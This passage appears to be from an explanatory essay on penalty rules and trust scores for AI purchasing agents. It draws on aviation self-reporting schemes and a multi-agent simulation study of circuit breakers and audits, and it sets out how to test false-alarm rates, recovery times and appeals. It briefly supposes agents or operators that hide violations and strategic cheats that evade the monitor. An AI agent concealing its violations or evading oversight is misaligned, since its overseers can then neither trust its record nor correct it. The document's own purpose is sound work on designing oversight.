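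The manager can also readmit a few excluded agents at random, on small orders and under full supervision. If most of them behave well, the exclusions were probably too broad. This test could miss strategic cheats, so the manager should leave out agents if there is strong evidence that they have engaged in evasion.

### Immunity for those who report mistakes

Fear of penalties also leads people to hide mistakes that others could learn from. Aviation regulators address this by limiting penalties for people who report their own mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and removes names from reports before sharing them. If a pilot files a report within 10 days of a violation, the US aviation regulator can still record the violation, but it normally waives the fine or licence suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots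 with another violation in the previous five years.

Fear of punishment can keep many mistakes from being reported. In 2001 Denmark gave confidentiality and protection from punishment to aviation staff who reported their own mistakes. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, the air traffic control service received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Most of the increase probably came from mistakes that controllers would previously have kept quiet, since the number of actual mistakes is unlikely to have risen 65-fold.

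A trust score can discourage disclosure even if nobody imposes a fine. Suppose two agents each complete 205 orders and commit five violations. The first agent's operator reports all five, while the second agent's operator hides them and the manager discovers only one. With a penalty weight of 10, the first agent scores 0.80 and the second scores 0.95.

The discount for self-reported violations could apply to the score too, with a weight of 1 if the operator reports a violation promptly and 10 if the manager has to discover it. The open operator's agent would then score 0.97 and rank first. The discount needs limits like those in aviation, since an operator could otherwise allow any number of violations and report each one. The lighter weight should apply only if the violation was accidental and the operator repairs the fault.

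### The cost of strict controls in simulations

In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated the downsides of strict controls in a small economy of AI agents. Their system gives each interaction a "soft label", an estimated probability that it is beneficial, instead of calling it good or bad. They measured toxicity, the average probability that an accepted interaction was harmful, and welfare, the agents' total payoff.

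The paper's main claim is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40%, from 181 to 109, without reducing toxicity, which stayed at 0.300. This comparison is unreliable because the strict version also had more bad agents and different payoffs. A better test comes from the runs that changed only the toxicity level at which a "circuit breaker" temporarily froze an agent.

| Freezes agents with toxicity above | Average toxicity | Welfare |
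|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting had the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity. Aiersilan and Savitt don't explain why. But an ordinary interaction in these simulations had about a 30% chance of being harmful, so a limit of 20% probably froze many honest agents. Moving from the loosest setting to 0.35 reduced toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a harmful interaction does.

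Other controls did little for safety. Raising the share of audited interactions from zero to 50% left toxicity almost unchanged and reduced welfare by 5%. Cutting every agent's reputation by 30% at regular intervals made both measures slightly worse, which is a reason not to let good records fade too quickly.

The agents in these runs followed fixed scripts and couldn't respond to a penalty by behaving better, so the simulations measure the losses that controls cause and their effect on who takes part, but not deterrence. In a companion simulation, the system adjusted how strictly it screened interactions and made agents pay for the harm they caused. Toxicity was 34% lower and welfare 137% higher than under a fixed standard.

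In tests with language models, agents told to be safe scored slightly worse on toxicity than others because the scoring software treated their cautious language as a lack of cooperation. A purchasing agent that often asked whether a payment had been approved could lose trust in the same way, even though the manager would want it to ask.

### Testing a penalty rule

A designer can check a rule for these problems before using it and keep checking afterwards.

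| Measure | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Run the rule on old orders that people have verified as clean | Send clean test orders through the live monitor |
| Time to recover | Add one false alarm to a clean record and count the orders until full access returns | Track how long wrongly sanctioned agents take to regain access |
| Share of honest agents under sanction | Simulate honest agents for as long as real ones will run | Investigate a random sample of sanctioned agents |
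| Appeals upheld | Give reviewers old cases with known answers | Track the results of appeals and review some sanctions that nobody appealed |

Small tests provide little information about the false-alarm rate. If the rule flags none of 150 independent clean orders, the designer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% takes about 300 such orders, again with none flagged. The test orders should include unfamiliar tasks, since testing only routine orders will underestimate the rate.

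Recovery should take less time than the average gap between false alarms, which is 50 orders at a false-alarm rate of 2%. With a penalty weight of 10, the purchasing agent would need 210 orders to recover and would face about four more false alarms in that time. Under the Bayesian rule, it would recover in 14 orders, usually without another false alarm.

The share of honest agents under sanction depends on both the false-alarm rate and the length of the sanction. If each false alarm suspends an agent for the time it takes to complete 50 orders, a 2% false-alarm rate keeps half of all honest agents suspended at any time. If confirmation clears nine out of ten false alarms before the suspension starts, the share falls to 9%. If that is still too high, the designer can shorten the suspension or let the agent keep working under supervision.

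Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. Suppose a company imposes 100 sanctions, operators appeal against 20, and reviewers overturn 10. The manager then examines 20 of the 80 unappealed sanctions and finds 3 mistakes, which suggests about 12 among the 80. The company has therefore probably made about 22 mistakes, more than twice as many as the appeals revealed. Operators may file few appeals only because they find the process too slow or expect to lose, so someone other than the person who imposed the sanction should review the appeal.
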